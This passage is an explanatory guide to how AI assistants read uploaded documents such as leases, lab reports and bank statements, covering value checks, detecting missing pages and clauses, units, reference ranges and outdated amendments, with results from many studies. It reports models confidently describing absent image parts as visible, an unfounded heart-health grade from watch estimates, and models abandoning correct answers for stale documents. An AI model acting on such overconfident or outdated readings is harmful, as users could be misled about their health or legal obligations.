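Accuracy may also depend on where in a document the answer lies. Verma and colleagues generated 200 artificial reports averaging 51 pages, so that they knew the correct answer to every question. They gave eight vision models only the page images and had GPT-5 grade the answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 72.5% correct overall. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 31.4% correct, although it scores 92.0% on DocVQA, an established test that uses single pages. The two tests also ask different questions, so the gap can't be attributed to length alone.

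For the questions about charts, the researchers compared accuracy by the chart's position in the report. The table shows four of the eight models:

| Model | First third | Middle third | Last third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.8% | 71.7% | 78.4% |
| Qwen3.5-VL-122B | 82.0% | 63.5% | 66.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.0% | 41.9% | 46.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 41.8% | 34.2% | 30.1% |

Five of the eight models in the full results did worst in the middle third. The paper's abstract describes a more uniform pattern across six models. Each third has only about 200 questions, so a difference of less than about nine points could be chance. GPT-5.4's dip is within that range, but Qwen3.5's fall of 18.5 points is well outside it.

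The number of pages in each image had a larger effect on one model. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 37% of all questions correctly with one page per image and 79% with ten. GPT-4o did slightly worse with ten. When a model answers questions about a long document poorly, the cause may therefore be how an app prepared the images, which neither the user nor the model can easily detect.

The position results cover only charts, so they don't show that a model is more likely to misread a clause on page 60 of the tenant's packet than one on page 5. But many of the errors were plausible values that did not appear in the chart, which is a good reason to check a number against the page before relying on it.

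### Five checks on a critical value

An assistant can't verify every character and doesn't need to. The checks below are for values that would change the answer, such as the rent, a notice period or a potassium result. They are ordered from those that software can do without the user noticing to those that need the user's help.

The assistant should start by comparing the extracted text with the rendered page. Software can look for footers and footnotes that appear only on the page, hidden sheets that appear only in the text, and numbers that differ between the two. In the budget spreadsheet, this would reveal the two different totals. The assistant should then report both figures, because silently choosing one would hide the discrepancy.

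The assistant should next read each critical value twice, in different ways. For a PDF or an Office file, the first reading can come from the extracted text and the second from an image of the relevant page. The second reading should be done without the result of the first, since a model that has already seen "4.1" may read a smudged number as 4.1. Both readings should cover the label, sign and unit as well as the digits, because both could return "5.9" even if one took it from the potassium row and the other from the row below.

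Li's trials offer some support for this approach. In the document app Notion, all four models began with extracted text. Grok 4.6 also used a vision model to look at the rendered pages, and it was the only one not misled in any of the five scenarios.

Scans need a different pair of reading methods to compare. For printed text, a vision model and a traditional OCR program pair well because they tend to make different errors. *MedRepBench* found that adding OCR text consistently helped vision models recover more from laboratory reports. For handwriting, two vision models are probably better. When Hsu and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini traditional OCR output from the handwritten memory tests, it got only 28% of the scores right, so comparing a vision model's reading with that output would constantly raise false alarms.

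Researchers had GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4-mini read each page separately, accepted the result if the two agreed completely, and sent the rest to a person. The models agreed on 63.8% of pages. On those pages, 97.5% of the scores were correct, compared with 88.0% for the best single model on all pages. Some of that gain must come from the models agreeing more often on easy pages. The researchers estimate that the method would cut the human work on 10,000 forms from about 74 hours to 27.

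Even with agreement, 2.5% of the scores were wrong. If two readers each misread 5% of values and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on only 0.25% of values (0.05 × 0.05). If both misread the same faint digits, the figure could approach 5%. Two models from one company, reading the same poor photograph, may be closer to the second case. When the readings disagree, the more plausible one isn't necessarily right, because a model may "correct" a word to something more plausible.

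Arithmetic provides a third check. Suppose a bank statement opens at $1,200, shows one deposit of $2,500 and withdrawals of $85, $1,450 and $320, and closes at $1,845. If the model reads $85 as $850, the closing balance comes to $1,080, which is $765 too low. Moving a decimal point one place to the right adds nine times the original amount, so dividing $765 by nine gives $85 and points to the misread line. Where a document has no totals, the model can check roughly whether a figure is a plausible size. A measurement of 11455 mm is more than 11 meters, which is absurd in a medical report.

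Checking a total against its line items won't reveal an error that affects every figure equally. In Li's experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 found that the budget's total of 1,000,000 matched the sum of the line items, because extraction had left the scaling off every figure. A mismatch doesn't prove a misreading, because the issuer may have made a mistake, a page may be missing, or someone may have edited a figure. The assistant should reread the numbers before it raises any of these possibilities.

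The assistant should quote the value with its location, such as "Potassium 5.9 mmol/L, page 2, third row." *RAPTOR+* (2026), a study of cancer referral forms, distinguishes values that the document doesn't support from values that may be correct but that the system can't locate. A clinician can't quickly confirm either kind. Quoting the row label and unit also makes it easier to spot a value read from the wrong row. A model can invent a location too, so software should confirm that the quoted words appear there.

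If doubt remains, the assistant should ask the user, who can often see the original. It should ask "What total do you see on your screen?" rather than "Is the total 1,000,000?", because a hurried user may just agree with the second. If the document is a photograph, the assistant can ask for a closer shot of the line it needs.

The assistant should ask about an unclear value only when the possible readings lead to different advice. If a smudged potassium result could be 4.1 or 4.7 mmol/L, the assistant can say that it is normal either way. If it could be 4.1 or 6.1, the assistant should find out which is correct before reassuring anyone, because 6.1 may need prompt medical attention.

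## Finding what is missing from a document

If a tenant uploads nine pages of a twelve-page lease, an assistant can read every word correctly and still reach a wrong conclusion about the lease because of what is on the other three. Someone can catch a misread rent by checking the figure on the page, but a reader can notice a missing clause only by knowing what the document should contain.

In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) planted errors in answer keys, which are meant to list every acceptable answer to a question. Models that reviewed the keys caught wrongly added answers six to seven times as often as missing ones. A reviewer can catch an added answer by checking whether each listed answer belongs, but has to think of a missing answer to notice that it isn't there.

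### Missing lines in poems, numbers and code

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) was the first general test of how well language models notice missing text. It gave 14 models a document and a copy with about 10% of its lines removed, then asked which lines were missing. The 4,302 tests used poems, sequences of numbers, and GitHub pull requests (proposed changes to software code).

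The score, called F1, combines the share of missing lines that the model lists with the share of listed lines that are really missing. A model therefore can't do well by listing the whole document. The table shows three of the original results and a later rerun:

| Model | Poems | Number sequences | Code changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 |
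| GPT-4o | 38.4 | 48.1 | 39.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (2026 rerun) | 98.6 | 100 | 23.4 or 44.7, depending on the prompt |

Models found added text much more easily than missing text. When Fu and colleagues inserted lines from Harry Potter instead of removing lines, three models scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on code. Their scores on omissions were 56.9% lower on average.

Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates each part of a text to the others. Attention works by matching against "keys", which the model computes from the text it receives, so a removed line has no key to match. In support of this, scores rose by 35.7% on average when the researchers put a marker wherever a line was missing. But the markers also show the model where to look, so the experiment doesn't prove that attention is the cause. Markers also aren't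 a practical fix for uploads, because anyone who could place them would already know where the gaps were.

The models also did worse when fewer lines were missing. Fu and colleagues suspect that a model can recite a long missing passage in one run, but scattered gaps keep interrupting it. A lease that lacks one short clause may be closer to the harder case, where few lines are missing.

These models are now out of date, and the website for AbsenceBench (*Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*) still has 2025 models at the top of its leaderboard. Benjelloun, Martins Bianco and colleagues (2026) reran the benchmark in *Croissant Tasks*, where AI agents rebuilt several published tests. Claude Sonnet 4 scored almost perfectly on the poems and number sequences. On code, it found over 92% of the missing lines but raised many false alarms, listing an average of 13 or 26 lines, depending on the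 prompt, when fewer than four were missing.

Some of the improvement came from the setup. In the first attempt, the scores on the two versions of the test were 71.3 and 58.6 across all three domains. After the researchers split the work into batches and checked that the output skipped nothing, the scores rose to 96.1 and 91.6.

More recent models still have trouble with missing parts of images. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) tested nine vision models on pictures with an essential part edited out. On the edited pictures, the models recognized that the part wasn't visible 40% to 70% of the time (54% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 47% for GPT-6.1 Sol), although they answered correctly on at least 94% of the originals. When they were wrong, they more often described the missing part as clearly visible than as hard to see. An assistant could make the same mistake with an empty signature box on a scanned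 lease, though the rate for documents may differ.

### Missing facts in clinical notes

In AbsenceBench the model has the original, so ordinary comparison software could find every missing line. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) studies a harder problem in the notes written by AI scribes. These programs listen to a medical consultation and draft the doctor's note. In three published audits, omissions made up between 54% and 86% of all errors in such notes. A common safeguard is to give a second model the transcript and the note and ask it to report any problems. The second model has the transcript but no correct note to compare with the draft.

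The researchers built 500 pairs of notes, each made up of a sound note and a copy with one planted fault. In 298 pairs they removed a fact, and in the other 202 they added or altered one. They worked out the correct contents from the transcripts rather than clinicians' notes, because all 98 of the clinician-written notes they audited differed from the transcript in at least one important way.

They then tried eight versions of the checking model, varying whether the prompt asked about missing information as well as unsupported statements, whether the answer was yes/no or a score from 0 to 10, and whether the model answered once or eight times.

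The first measure was how often the model rated the faulty note below the matching note without the fault. Guessing would score 0.5. The eight versions scored 0.79 to 0.94 when the fault was an added or altered fact, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission. Two versions rerun on a Gemini model showed the same gap.

In real use there is no complete version of the note to compare with, and the results were worse without one. The most sensitive version flagged 42.3% of the notes with omissions but also 32.1% of the complete ones. The version that ranked the pairs best flagged 8.3% of the notes with omissions and 6.5% of the complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

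Rewording the prompt did little. One company's existing prompt included an instruction not to treat omissions as errors, and deleting it didn't help. Adding an instruction to report omissions raised detection from 13.1% to 25.6%, but the false-alarm rate stayed at 12.1%, which the researchers considered too high for the method to be usable. Asking the model eight times and combining its answers only slightly improved the ranking of the pairs. The researchers also used a program called GEPA to rewrite the prompts automatically, but none of its improvements carried over to new notes.

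People may not have the same weakness. Fox and colleagues cite a separate study of AI-drafted messages to patients, in which physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors, between a quarter and a third of each. The task was different, so the comparison is rough.

### Listing the facts and checking each one

Detection improved when the researchers replaced the question "Is anything missing?" with a list of specific facts to look for, which they did in two ways.

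In one pipeline, a model lists the important facts in the transcript, about 39 of them, without seeing the note. Another step removes weak or duplicate facts and grades the rest by medical importance. The checking model then looks for each remaining fact in the note, and the pipeline flags the note if any critical fact is missing.

The other was a single prompt that told the model to list the facts and then check them, all in one answer. GEPA wrote this prompt during its search, but it worked well only after the researchers gave the model room to reason.

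| Method | Notes with an omission that it flagged | Complete notes that it wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary checker that ranked pairs best | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Pipeline with separate facts | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Single prompt that lists and checks | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The single prompt found more omissions and cost about 5 cents a note, compared with 45 cents for the pipeline. But it returns only a score, while the pipeline identifies the missing fact. A doctor who learns that the note lacks a drug allergy can fix it at once. Both detection figures count flags raised for any reason, so they overstate how often each method caught the actual omission.

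Most of the benefit came from requiring a separate verdict on each fact. When the checking model received the list but still gave one overall score, its ability to rank the pairs rose only from 0.57 to 0.63, compared with 0.79 when it judged each fact separately. More reasoning also helped, but a model with both the list and extra reasoning reached only 0.70 when it gave a single score.

How the pipeline used those verdicts also mattered. In one comparison, averaging them into a completeness score caught 7.6% of the faulty notes, while flagging any note that lacked a critical fact caught 20.6%, both with a false-alarm rate of 2.1%. One missing fact out of 38 barely lowers an average, so a document described as "97% complete" could still lack a critical fact.

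Neither method could detect that the researchers had removed the main statement of a fact when the note also mentioned it elsewhere. The pipeline flagged none of these 57 notes, and the single prompt flagged 4, about as many as expected from false alarms alone. These removals lose less information, since a careful reader may still find the fact. But the remaining mention was nearly always under a different heading, so someone checking the examination findings, for instance, might miss it.

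Both methods also raised many more false alarms on real notes from three commercial scribes. The pipeline flagged 51.7% of the notes with a confirmed omission and 22.4% of the notes that reviewers had cleared. The single prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%, which fell to 32.2% and 5.2% after the researchers reset its threshold. Some of the alarms on cleared notes may have been correct, because the reviewers could have missed omissions.

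The study comes from Composo, a company that builds tools for evaluating AI, and the researchers designed the pipeline themselves. A physician compared the pipeline with an ordinary checker on ten disputed notes, without knowing which was which, and agreed with the pipeline every time, but that physician is also a co-author. The researchers have released the note pairs, prompts and most of the models' judgments, so others can check the main results. The gap between additions and omissions is probably the most reliable finding, since it appeared in two model families and Chen and colleagues found a similar gap in answer keys.

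### When there is no original to compare with

A person who uploads a lease rarely has a transcript of what the two sides agreed, so the assistant has to infer what the lease should contain from the lease itself and from its knowledge of similar documents.

In *Better Call CLAUSE*, Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) tested how well models find what is missing from contracts. They cite a case where a contract lacked a waiver of consequential damages, a clause that would have ruled out claims for indirect losses. The omission led to a $14.5 million liability, more than twenty times the fee for the work.

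The test used more than 7,500 altered contracts, made by having Gemini 2.0 Flash plant flaws in US commercial contracts. In one kind of omission, the contract refers to a term, clause or definition that isn't there. In the other, it lacks something that the law requires. The models were given only the altered contract and had to quote and explain each flaw.

The table gives results for flaws within the contract's own text, using one of the two contract collections and a prompt without an example. The last column covers only the tests on omissions and gives the share of a model's reported problems that matched no planted flaw.

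| Model | Omissions missed | Contradictions missed | Reports that matched no planted flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 80.8% | 73.0% | 84.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 70.8% | 58.7% | 70.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58.6% | 54.8% | 81.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 77.5% | 62.3% | 84.9% |

In this collection, all four models missed omissions more often than any other kind of flaw in the text, though they missed inconsistent terminology nearly as often. The gap between omissions and other flaws was much smaller than in the clinical notes, because the models were poor at finding flaws of every kind.

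These models are old, and some are small, so current assistants probably do better. The scoring may also exaggerate the problem. A model got credit only if the passage it quoted shared a sentence with the planted flaw, and a missing clause may leave no obvious sentence to quote. Some unmatched reports may also describe real flaws that were in the contracts from the start. The results are better evidence that an open request to find problems works badly than they are of how often today's models fail.

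### An expected-contents checklist

The approach that worked on clinical notes can be adapted to uploads. The assistant lists what a document of this type should contain, looks for each item separately, and records the page where it appears.

For common types of document, the developer should supply a checklist of expected contents. When Chen and colleagues asked models to pick out all the words that fit a rule, the models did much worse than when they judged one word at a time. A checklist that a model writes without reasoning first may therefore leave things out. Reasoning almost eliminated the difference for GPT-5.1 when the rule was simple, so a model that has to write its own checklist for an unusual document should be allowed to reason first.

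The table gives a starting list for four kinds of document, with an example of an internal clue for each:

| Document | Contents to look for | Clue that something is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Lease | Parties, address, term, rent, deposit, notice, early departure, subletting, signatures, addenda | The last page is numbered 9 of 12 |
| Other contract | Definitions, payment, ways to end the contract, time to fix a breach, duties that continue afterward, place for disputes, signatures, exhibits | A capitalized term has no definition |
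| Laboratory report | Patient, collection date, every test in the panel, units, normal ranges, comments | A panel of eight tests has six results |
| Bank statement | Account holder, period, opening and closing balances, every transaction | One month's closing balance differs from the next month's opening balance |

Clues inside a document are stronger evidence that something is missing than general expectations about what it should contain. If the last page received is numbered 9 of 12, three more pages existed, and a reference to Exhibit A shows that someone planned to attach one. But a lease without a subletting clause may never have had one. *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency* (2026) found that termination clauses drafted by AI models often lacked a period for fixing a breach or any duties that apply after the contract ends. An assistant that finds no such terms should say that the pages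 it received don't contain them, not that a page is missing.

Page numbers are the quickest clue to missing pages, but the assistant should read them from an image of the page, since text extraction may drop the footers. It should compare each number with the next, because a document missing a sheet from the middle still has a normal last page. If the pages have no numbers, a sentence that breaks off at the bottom of one page and doesn't continue on the next suggests that something between them is missing.

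To find missing parts of a contract, the assistant should list every reference to another clause, schedule, exhibit or addendum and check that the file contains each one. It should also check that the file defines each capitalized term, since contracts usually capitalize the terms they define. If "Permitted Transfer" appears in three clauses and the file doesn't define it, the missing definition could change the meaning of all three.

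A partial test panel needs particular care. A basic metabolic panel, a common blood test, normally has eight results, including potassium. If the uploaded page shows six and potassium isn't among them, the patient's potassium level is unknown. The result may be on the next page, or the laboratory may still be working on it. An assistant that reports "no abnormal results" may lead the patient to think their potassium was normal.

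Sometimes, though, absence does mean "no". If a clinic confirms that its list of a patient's prescriptions is complete, it hasn't prescribed any drug that isn't listed. *ClosureBench* (2026) tests whether models can follow a stated rule about when absence means "no" and when it means "unknown". A program that applied one rule to everything would get 70% of the answers right, but it would fail every case where a different rule should change the answer. When the prompt stated that only certain parts of a record were complete, models often answered "unknown" even about the complete parts. An assistant can therefore err by asking for a document it doesn't need, as well as by treating a gap as a "no".

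An assistant should search for gaps as a separate step from answering the question, because a correct answer doesn't show that it noticed what was missing. In *EviBench* (2026), which tests models on questions about products, GPT-5.5 chose the right answer 86.8% of the time but correctly identified whether the evidence was complete, missing or conflicting only 38.5% of the time.

### The nine-page lease

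Suppose the tenant who wants to move out early rents a home in Florida for $1,250 a month, with seven months remaining.

The footers in the page images run from 1 of 12 to 9 of 12, so the last three pages are missing. The assistant then looks for each item on the lease checklist. It finds the parties, address, term, rent, deposit and notice address on the nine pages, but no signatures and nothing on subletting or early departure.

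The cross-references help identify what is missing. Clause 2 makes the term "subject to Addendum B", and clause 16 requires the tenant to follow the house rules in Exhibit A. Neither attachment is in the file. Clause 5 allows the landlord to deduct any "Early Termination Fee" from the deposit, but no clause defines that fee or gives its amount.

If the assistant checks only whether the lease mentions early termination, it will find clause 5 and move on. This resembles the clinical notes in which a fact remained under another heading. The checklist should instead cover the amount of the fee and evidence that the tenant accepted it, both of which are missing from the file.

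Addendum B may well be the separate sheet that Florida law requires for a fixed early-termination fee, but its title doesn't appear on the nine pages, so it could cover something else, such as parking. The assistant also can't tell whether the addendum, the signatures and the house rules are all on the missing pages or whether some are in another file. It shouldn't guess at the fee. Even all twelve pages might not include a later amendment.

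The assistant ranks the gaps by how much each missing item could change the answer. If the tenant signed an early-termination addendum, the fee can be at most two months' rent, or $2,500. Otherwise the landlord may claim rent for the remaining seven months, up to $8,750, or possibly less if a new tenant moves in. No other gap is likely to change the answer as much.

Fox and colleagues' results show why this ranking matters. When they let the pipeline flag notes for missing facts of middling importance as well as critical ones, detection rose to 59.0%, but the pipeline also flagged 35.7% of the complete notes. An assistant that reports every missing item with equal weight would make Addendum B hard to notice among less important items such as the house rules.

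| Rank | Gap | Evidence for it | Possible effect on the cost of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Addendum B, including any choice the tenant made and signed | Clause 2 refers to it, and the fee in clause 5 has no definition | The difference between at most $2,500 and as much as $8,750 |
| 2 | The signature page, with its date | The nine pages have no signatures | Helps show whether the tenant accepted a fee when making the agreement |
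| 3 | A clause on subletting or finding a replacement tenant | Many leases have one, but nothing here refers to it | Could lower the cost, if the clause exists |
| 4 | Exhibit A, the house rules | Clause 16 refers to it | Probably none, apart from possible deductions from the deposit |

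## Supplying dates, amendments, units and other outside context

A document can be complete, genuine and correctly read, and still not answer the user's question by itself. A blood glucose of 25 is dangerously low in the units American laboratories use and dangerously high in the units British ones use. A tenant's complete twelve-page lease may give the wrong rent if the tenant and landlord later signed an amendment. Checking the file for gaps may not help, because the missing information was never part of it.

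### Units and reference ranges

American laboratories report glucose in milligrams per deciliter (mg/dL), while many other countries use millimoles per liter (mmol/L). A millimole of glucose weighs about 180 milligrams, and a liter contains ten deciliters, so:

1 mmol/L = 180 mg/L = 18 mg/dL

A glucose reading of 5.5 mmol/L is 99 mg/dL, using a conversion factor of 18. That factor applies only to glucose; for cholesterol, a heavier molecule, the factor is about 38.7.

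*Advice for Diabetes Self-Management by ChatGPT Models* (2025) describes how several now-outdated ChatGPT models responded to a user with a blood sugar of 25. Some treated the number as extremely low and others as extremely high, and none asked for the unit. A reading of 25 mg/dL is an emergency that calls for sugar, but 25 mmol/L equals 450 mg/dL, and sugar would raise it further.

The unit of a glucose reading is usually clear from its size. A reading of 100 is almost certainly in mg/dL, because 100 mmol/L would be 1,800 mg/dL. Only readings between about 20 and 35 are plausible in both units, so an assistant rarely needs to ask.

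A result also needs a reference range, which usually covers the middle 95% of healthy people, so one healthy person in 20 falls outside it on any given test. If the eight results in a basic metabolic panel were unrelated, a healthy person would have a 34% chance of at least one "abnormal" result (1 − 0.95⁸). An assistant should therefore describe a result just outside the range as slightly high or low. In *LLMonFHIR*, a study of an app that answers patients' questions from their own records, physicians found that the app sometimes called such results excessively high.

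The right range depends on the patient. *Learning Normal Representations for Blood Biomarkers* (2026) lists ranges from the American Board of Internal Medicine, including two that differ by sex:

| Test | Range for women | Range for men | Same number, different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hemoglobin, which carries oxygen | 12.0–16.0 g/dL | 14.0–18.0 g/dL | 13.0 is normal for a woman and low for a man |
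| Creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys remove | 0.5–1.1 mg/dL | 0.7–1.3 mg/dL | 1.2 is normal for a man and high for a woman |

The right reference range also depends on age, pregnancy and the type of specimen. *LabQAR*, a collection of reference ranges for testing language models, needed 550 ranges to cover 363 tests. Results can also vary with the laboratory's instruments and methods, so the range printed on the patient's report is usually the best to use.

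Patients often leave that range out when they ask about a result. Meyer, Schömig and Streichert's *ChatGPT and reference intervals* (2025) tested three older ChatGPT models with 726,000 requests for the normal ranges of many tests, always for an invented 30-year-old man or woman of the same height and weight. For the typical test, the standard deviation was about 16% of the average for the upper limit and 27% for the lower limit. A borderline result could therefore be judged normal in one chat and high in the next. GPT-4o was much more consistent than GPT-3.5 Turbo. The analysis left out 75 tests for which the models kept changing units, so it probably understates the variation.

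Meyer and colleagues conclude that chatbots should refuse to interpret a result when the user gives no reference range. That seems too strict. A hemoglobin of 7 g/dL is low by any laboratory's adult range, and a user who is told nothing may not seek care. The range matters most when a result is near either end of it.

### Timing, earlier results and the sample

Suppose a report gives a glucose level of 115 mg/dL. By the American Diabetes Association thresholds listed in *LLM-Based Support for Diabetes Diagnosis* (2025), a fasting result of 100 to 125 indicates prediabetes, and 126 or more indicates diabetes. A result of 115 would be unremarkable after lunch, and the report may omit whether the patient had eaten.

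Earlier results can change the meaning of a lab result in the normal range. A man's creatinine could rise from 0.7 to 1.2 mg/dL in a week without leaving that range, but a rise that steep can be a sign of kidney injury. If it had been 1.2 for ten years, it would be much less worrying.

The condition of the sample can also affect a potassium result. Red blood cells contain far more potassium than the fluid around them, so if cells in the sample have burst, the result can be high even when the patient's level is normal. Laboratories often note this in a comment, so the assistant should look for one. It shouldn't use the possibility of burst cells to dismiss a result that may need urgent attention.

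### Interpreting results with and without clinical context

Ye, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Evaluation of GPT-5, Grok 4, and DeepSeek R1*, tested how context affects the models' diagnoses from the complete blood counts of 100 patients with blood diseases. Each model received the blood count, the patient's age and sex, the main complaint, the examination findings and the doctor's initial suspicion. When the researchers repeated the test without the doctor's suspicion, the share of cases in which the model's first diagnosis matched the final one fell from 93% to 79% for GPT-5, from 92% to 77% for DeepSeek R1 and from 89% to 72% for Grok 4.

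This shows the value of a doctor's informed guess more than the value of context in general, since all the other information stayed in the prompt. Some of the benefit may also have come from models copying the doctor's guess. Grok 4 agreed with the guess in 96 cases, more often than it reached the correct diagnosis. DeepSeek R1 agreed in only 80 cases but diagnosed 92 correctly.

Someone who uploads only a blood count gives the assistant even less information than the models had in the second test, so accuracy may be lower still. The study excluded patients with normal counts, so it couldn't measure how often models alarm healthy people. Ulutaş and Pekmezci (2026), in *Laboratory Medicine Decision Support*, compared ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 on 100 teaching cases, but such cases tend to include the history that a patient might leave out.

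Context can also mislead. In *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology*, adding clinical information raised diagnostic accuracy on medical images from 10.6% to 24.0%, but it also turned some correct diagnoses into wrong ones. The models often relied on the text more than the image, even when the text was vague. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* reports that demographic details can lead models to favor stereotypes over clinical evidence.

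Even relevant details are hard to use well. *Evaluation of Causal Reasoning for Large Language Models in Contextualized Clinical Scenarios* (Bhasuran, Prosperi and colleagues, 2025) tested two older models on 99 questions about how factors such as age, smoking and obesity affect common blood tests. Most of the four expert raters accepted 91% of the answers about what would happen if something changed, such as the patient quitting smoking, but only 68% of the answers about whether a factor was associated with a result. An assistant that learns that a patient smokes shouldn't assume that smoking explains a test result.

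### A heart-health grade from watch data

In January 2026, a newspaper columnist connected ChatGPT Health to a decade of Apple Watch data, including 29 million steps and 6 million heartbeat measurements, and asked for a simple score for heart health and longevity. It returned an F, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *I let ChatGPT analyze a decade of my Apple Watch data*. After the columnist added medical records, it returned a D for cardiovascular health. The columnist's doctor disagreed, considering the risk of a heart attack so low that insurance probably wouldn't pay for an extra fitness test.

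ChatGPT had the columnist's weight, blood pressure and cholesterol, but based much of its assessment on VO2 max, the most oxygen the body can use during exercise. Measuring it properly requires a treadmill and a mask, but the watch only estimates it. Eric Topol, a cardiologist at the Scripps Research Institute, called the assessment "baseless". He also objected to its emphasis on heart-rate variability, another watch measurement, which he considered too imprecise to be a main basis for the grade.

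*Investigating the accuracy of Apple Watch VO2 max measurements* compared the watch's estimates with treadmill tests in 30 people. The estimates averaged about 6 mL/kg/min too low, but the error varied widely between people. Based on the study's limits of agreement, someone with a treadmill result of 40 could get a watch estimate from about 22 to 46, a range that could include both poor and good grades.

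A measured value and an estimate can both appear in a health record as "VO2 max", so how someone obtained a number is part of its provenance. The same applies to trends. The columnist's resting heart rate shifted sharply with each new watch, which suggests that some of the changes came from the devices, but ChatGPT treated them as changes in health.

The grade also varied from F to B when the columnist repeated the question. ChatGPT sometimes lost track of the columnist's age and gender or left out recent blood tests, which may explain some of the variation. OpenAI said it couldn't reproduce the swings, and that ChatGPT may weigh data sources slightly differently in each conversation. Claude gave grades from C to B− and was also not critical enough of the VO2 max estimate.

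This was one person's experience with an early version that OpenAI has since revised, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. But an assistant can avoid the central mistake by checking how each number was obtained and giving less weight to the estimates.

### Amendments and other documents outside a contract

The meaning of a contract can also depend on things outside its pages:

| Outside context | What it does | Example for a lease |
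|---|---|---|
| Amendment | Changes some terms and leaves the rest in force | Raises the rent from $1,250 to $1,300 in January |
| Side letter | Records a separate agreement, often on one point | The landlord agrees to waive a pet fee |
| Incorporated document | Becomes part of the contract because the contract says so | House rules that the landlord may update |
| Governing law | Limits which terms a court will enforce and fills some gaps | Florida's cap of two months' rent on an early-termination fee |
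| Replacement agreement | Ends the earlier contract and takes its place | A renewal with a new rent and no parking space |

The assistant needs the dates of both the lease and the side letter because their order can determine whether the side letter still applies. Many contracts have an "entire agreement" clause, which says that the signed contract replaces earlier promises. If the tenant signed a lease with this clause in June, the clause would usually cancel a side letter from May but not one from July.

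A document usually doesn't show changes made after it was written. Clause 2 of the lease refers to Addendum B, but the lease can't refer to amendments written later, so the assistant has to ask whether there are any.

Amendments can be difficult to combine correctly even when the assistant has all of them. Suppose the first amendment to a lease adds the sentence "The tenant may rent a parking space for $80 a month", and the second replaces $80 with $95 in that sentence. The second amendment makes no sense without the first, and a mistake in applying the first carries over to the second.

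In *Risks and Limits of Automatic Consolidation of Statutes*, Prior, Hof and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1-mini apply 908 amendments to sections of four German legal codes. The result matched the official text exactly in 50.33% of cases. For 117 chains averaging 2.79 amendments each, the rate was 20.51%.

The results scored about 97% similar to the correct text on automatic measures of meaning, but that score was misleading. A legal expert reviewed 100 of the results that didn't match and found that about half changed the law materially, for example by altering a threshold or turning "may" into "must". Most were easy to fix once found.

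Current assistants may do better, because GPT-4.1-mini is a small, old model and the researchers introduced some errors when they extracted text from the official PDFs. An assistant working on a contract can reduce the risk by quoting the original clause and each change to it in order. The user can then check every step, which is much harder with a merged text that has no record of the changes.

### Outdated documents and outdated memory

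Courts sometimes rely on old rules too. Prior and colleagues report that in October 2019 a German court barred evening matches at SC Freiburg's new soccer stadium. The court applied noise limits that a revised regulation had raised by five decibels two years earlier.

*Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) measured how often outdated documents mislead language models. The researchers collected 317 cases in which official medical advice, law, software instructions or platform policies had changed. They identified the questions a model answered correctly on its own, then repeated those questions with a dated statement of the old advice.

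Given the old advice, Llama-3.1-8B changed 30% of its correct medical answers and Qwen2.5-7B changed 37%. When the prompt also told the models to follow the document if it conflicted with their prior knowledge, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. A newer model, GPT-5.5, changed 74 of its 83 correct medical answers. The paper doesn't say whether that test included the instruction to follow the document, so the result may not apply to ordinary uploads. Each "document" was also a single recommendation, without surrounding text that might reveal its age.

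Giving the dates did little to help. In another experiment, two larger models were given the same old advice twice, once with a question dated while the advice was valid and once with a question dated later. Qwen2.5-72B changed its answer correctly in 6 of 50 cases and Llama-3.1-70B in 7. When the prompt stated when the advice had stopped applying, Qwen did so in all 50 cases and Llama in 47. An app should therefore tell the model "this guidance applied until March 2024" where it can, rather than rely on the date at the top of the page.

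Recognizing that a document is old may not be enough to prevent wrong answers either. Llama-3.1-8B labeled all 87 outdated medical recommendations as superseded, though it also mislabeled 39 of the current ones. When instructed to follow the document in a separate test, it still answered 35 of 53 questions incorrectly.

A model's memory can also be outdated. *BLT* (2023) gave models a newly amended section of US law and asked for its text. Claude 2.1 returned the old version in 17 of 1,000 cases. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) asked five models about official texts that had later been corrected, without giving them the documents. Of the 127 answers that matched either version, 57 gave the uncorrected one. When an upload conflicts with what the model remembers, the assistant should look for the current official source before deciding which is right.

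The newest version of a law isn't always the right one to use, because a dispute about last year's deposit may depend on the law as it stood then. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) includes German legal questions that require an old version of one provision and the current version of another. In *NitiBench+* (2026), a test on Thai law, using today's text for an earlier case lowered scores when an amendment had changed the rule, but not when it had changed only the wording. The models cited the right sections either way, so a user who checked only the section numbers wouldn't notice the mistake.

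When nobody has a full list of the changes to a document, the assistant should say which version it used and that it couldn't confirm whether there were later ones. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) studies this problem with incomplete amendment records.

### Questions that could change the interpretation

Asking for every possible detail would be tedious, and the radiology studies suggest that irrelevant details can make answers worse. As with an unclear digit, the assistant should ask only when the answer could change its interpretation. For example, the assistant needs to ask the patient's sex when hemoglobin is 13.0 g/dL, but not when it is 15.0, which is normal for both men and women.

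| Document | Question | When to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory report | What unit and normal range does the report give? | They are missing, and the result is near a limit or plausible in two units |
| Laboratory report | What are the patient's age and sex, and is the patient pregnant? | The result is normal for some of these groups and abnormal for others |
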